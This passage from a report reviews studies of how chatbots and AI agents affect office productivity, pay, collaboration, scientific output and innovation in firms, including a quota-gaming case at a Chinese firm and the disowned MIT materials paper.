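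A small share can still matter, because one request for twenty product ideas may be worth more to a firm than fifty corrected emails. The data also leave out Copilot's functions inside Word and Outlook, and people may go elsewhere for ideas. Counts and colleagues found that creative thinking made up a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Copilot use.

### Where the saved time goes

In the largest randomised trial in ordinary office work, Copilot saved time but did not clearly change what people produced. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports the trial, and Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarises the version updated in 2026. The researchers randomly gave Copilot to some of 7,137 knowledge workers in 66 firms for six months. Workers with access spent 1.4 hours (12%) less a week on email than those without it. This average includes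 the fifth of workers with access who did not use Copilot in the second half of the trial.

The first version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found no significant change in time spent in meetings or in the number of documents people completed. The later version found no clear change in how many tasks people did or in what kind of work they took on. People with Copilot also worked less outside regular hours, so some of the time they saved probably became free time, which benefits them but does not produce new products for the firm.

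The researchers also checked whether the effects were larger where more close colleagues had Copilot, since a team may need to change its habits together, and found no significant difference. Even in the teams with the most access, only 37% of coworkers had Copilot on average, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole department gets it.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations, including marketing, software development and journalism. Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. If that is accurate, most of them aren't wasting the time, but the extra work may be too small or too ordinary to show up as new output.

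About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of users whose employers promoted them. These tasks included drafting and generating ideas, as well as work that chatbots had created, such as checking the quality of AI output and writing rules for its use.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. They compared changes in pay and hours between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. The average effects were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire, dismiss or pay people differently from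 other workplaces.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and the new title reflects a greater emphasis on how work has been reorganised. People who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people switched to raise average earnings, and people already looking for a better job may be quicker to try new tools.

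The Danish result is compatible with the gains in experiments. If a chatbot makes someone 30% more productive at a tenth of their job, their total output rises by 3%. If a third of that gain goes to the worker, their pay rises by 1%, which is too small to detect in the Danish data. Employers may also keep the whole gain, at least until pay is next negotiated.

Pay and hours measure innovation only indirectly. A firm could launch twice as many products with the same staff on the same salaries. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for this because their records of firms' revenue ended in 2022. They suggest that firms may be going through a "productivity J-curve", spending money on training and reorganisation first and profiting only later. The figures would look the same if the gains were small and stayed small. The records also predate the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

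### People who use the tools often

Some studies of software logs report larger changes, but they compare people who chose how much to use the tool. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* describes research by Microsoft on people who used its AI tools more than 100 times in 20 weeks. Compared with the trend among other workers, their activity rose by 21.2% in programs for documents and similar work and by 7.1% in communication programs.

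This method removes lasting differences between people, such as one employee always writing more than another, but not differences that arise during the 20 weeks. Somebody with a large report due in that period would probably open Copilot more often and do more in Word, even if Copilot had no effect. Selecting frequent users makes this problem worse, since they are the people who happened to have the most work that suits Copilot.

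The logs also count actions, not results, and colleagues have to read the additional documents and messages. If people write messages faster and send more of them, that could explain why the logs show more communication even though people in the randomised trial spent less time on email. Reading the extra messages would then take up some of the time saved on writing.

### Who consults whom

A new idea often starts when someone learns what another department knows, so chatbots could affect innovation by changing who talks to whom. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and two colleagues tested this with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some, chosen at random, got an assistant that could draw on the firm's own information, while the rest worked as usual. According to HCL Review's *Organizational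 Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, the assistant ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could find customer histories, product specifications and past messages.

After three months, employees with the assistant worked with and consulted more colleagues:

| Average change over three months | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues they collaborated with | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Colleagues they exchanged knowledge with | +5.2 | +0.8 |

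Staff exchanged knowledge more with the technical support staff, whom the researchers call specialists, and this increase was larger than for the sales staff. The sales staff had a larger increase in projects carried out, about 3.6 each according to HCL Review. The assistant may have answered simple questions, so that salespeople took better questions to the specialists.

Two versions of the abstract of *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* give different explanations for the result. In one, the assistant makes collaboration easier by translating between people with different knowledge. In the revised version, it frees up time for collaboration. The versions also differ on whether the researchers randomly assigned whole teams or individual team members. If colleagues in the same team were in different groups, people without the assistant could have benefited from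 it through their teammates, which would make the measured effect too small.

A three-month trial with strong backing from managers may also create contacts between employees that do not last, because people who have just received the same new tool have a reason to talk to one another about it. The experiment counted projects but did not measure whether any were more innovative.

Other evidence suggests that a chatbot can replace conversations with colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that people who use language models for work tasks are less inclined to ask colleagues for help. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), software developers agreed that they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to teammates. Asking the AI was easier, but they did not think its feedback was more helpful.

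The type of assistant may explain part of the difference. A general chatbot can answer a programming question, so the user no longer needs to ask a colleague. An assistant that finds an old project file may also show who worked on the project. Intending to ask for help is also different from having contacts, since somebody could ask colleagues fewer routine questions and still work with more of them. No experiment here has compared the two kinds of assistant in the same firm.

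### When a firm demands 200 queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that made chatbot use compulsory after few staff used it voluntarily. In March 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 office, sales and research staff an assistant that ran on DeepSeek models and had access to the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month.

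The company then required everybody to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who repeatedly fell short had to pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But many were only filling a quota:

- Of those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220.
- Workers repeated an earlier query word for word, or asked about something unrelated to work, in 31% of all queries.
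- In the last working days of the month, staff sent more than twice as many queries a day as in the first half.

In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it from 200 to 100. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once, others switched later and 15 still required 200 in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees whose target had fallen with employees in the same company whose target had not. Before the change, usage and sales had followed similar trends in both groups.

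The lower target cut usage by 29 queries a month per employee, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The number of other queries hardly changed, and the number with the highest score for relevance to the job rose by 11.5. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

The fall in pointless queries is well established, but the size of the sales gain is doubtful. The figures come from salespeople in only eight branches, and the standard error implies a range from about 1% to 13%. The time saved also seems too small to explain the gain. Each employee sent 26 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. At one minute per query, that would save less than half an hour, or about 0.3% of working time. At five minutes, it would save little more than 1%. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush to meet the quota may also have interfered with selling, and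 that staff may have used the assistant for more relevant work, but they could not separate these explanations.

The study has a comparison group only for the reduction of the target. The company imposed the original rule everywhere at once, so the study cannot show how many people would have tried the assistant without it, or whether no target would have been better than a target of 100. It does show that the number of queries is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness. A manager who looked only at usage would have thought the policy was working best when nearly a third of the queries were worthless.

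Telling people how to use AI can backfire as well. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool. Employees who had to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs wrote worse documents, and far fewer of them, than those who used it as they liked. A separate training session that encouraged people to treat the AI as a "thought partner" was associated with better documents, but only among the highest-quality ones.

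### Scientists publish more on fewer topics

Published research is one of the few kinds of innovation that can be counted across whole fields. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise the use of AI methods from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 papers that used them, or 0.75%. Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers a year, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier.

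Much of this AI was not a chatbot. The papers go back to 1980, and the most common methods include older statistical techniques and image-recognition networks. Language models are also common, but Hao and colleagues call their results for the generative AI years preliminary. A scientist who used ChatGPT to think of a hypothesis or improve a draft would usually not mention it in the abstract, so the study's method would miss the uses most like those of knowledge workers in firms.

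The threefold difference also doesn't measure the effect of giving a scientist AI, because productive scientists in well-funded laboratories may be the first to adopt new methods. If one AI paper is enough to make somebody an AI user, counting can exaggerate the gap too, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to qualify. For example, if every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, compared with 7% for one with 10 papers, even if AI made neither more productive. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection. They conclude that AI contributes to the difference, but it's impossible to tell how much without random assignment.

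To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into an embedding, then compared how wide an area random batches of AI papers and of other papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. The pattern held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

The abstract describes this as a shrinking of the topics that science studies, but the comparison doesn't show that. AI papers cluster more than other papers do, but they make up less than 1% of papers. The total range of topics would shrink only if scientists gave up unusual topics to write AI papers.

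Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data, because the methods need data to learn from. This resembles the loss of diversity among chatbot users' ideas, but the cause is probably different. In a firm, the two effects could combine if staff took similar ideas from a chatbot and then pursued those for which the firm already had data.

AI papers also had smaller teams, with 1.33 fewer scientists on average. Most of the difference was in junior researchers who had not yet led a project (1.99 per team instead of 2.89). If firms reduce their teams in the same way, fewer juniors will get the supervised practice that seems to have helped senior patent lawyers learn from AI.

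### A study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* seemed for about six months to be the strongest evidence that AI increases innovation in firms. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper online in November 2024. In it, he described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he claimed that teams with an AI tool created 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

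According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the paper, and the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service cited it. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised it but later became concerned about its validity. They told the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025.

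On 16 May 2025, MIT published the outcome in *Assuring an accurate research record*, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor wrote that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT asked the website hosting the paper to remove it and informed the journal where the author had submitted it. It did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law.

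The paper would have been valuable because it appeared to follow one company's researchers from the discovery of a material to a patent and then to a product. The claimed gain shrank from 44% for discoveries to 39% for patents and 17% for products, as one would expect if a tool sped up discovery while the later steps stayed slow. That pattern can no longer be used as evidence for this idea. Reports and forecasts that used these percentages before May 2025 need to be redone without them.

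Losing this paper as evidence matters less for chatbots than for AI in general, because it studied a specialised model that proposed new materials with properties the researchers had asked for, and scientists did not converse with it. Even sound data would not have shown what happens when marketers or engineers get ChatGPT. The Kenyan experiment by Otis and colleagues, which found no average gain for small businesses, is closer to that question.

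### Agents that carry out projects

AI agents might remove some of the obstacles, because they can carry out a series of steps rather than answer one question at a time. Newer agents do much longer tasks than the advertising assistant that Ju and Aral tested in 2024. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's introduction in early 2026 of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which take typed instructions, change files and run programs. Software is a large part of many new products, but faster programming does not change the choice of product or the approval process.

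*TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than the best human expert, comes closer to a whole project. But its research projects were small and had no customers, so the result cannot show whether an agent could take a product from idea to launch.

A firm could test whether agents increase innovation by randomly assigning some projects to teams with agents and others to teams without them, then following both groups until launch. But few products succeed, so the test would need many projects. If 10% of projects without agents succeed and agents raise that to 15%, researchers would need about 680 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that starts 50 projects a year would need 27 years to start enough projects for both groups. Researchers would have to pool projects from several firms or use a result that arrives sooner,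 such as whether customers in a trial pay for the prototype.
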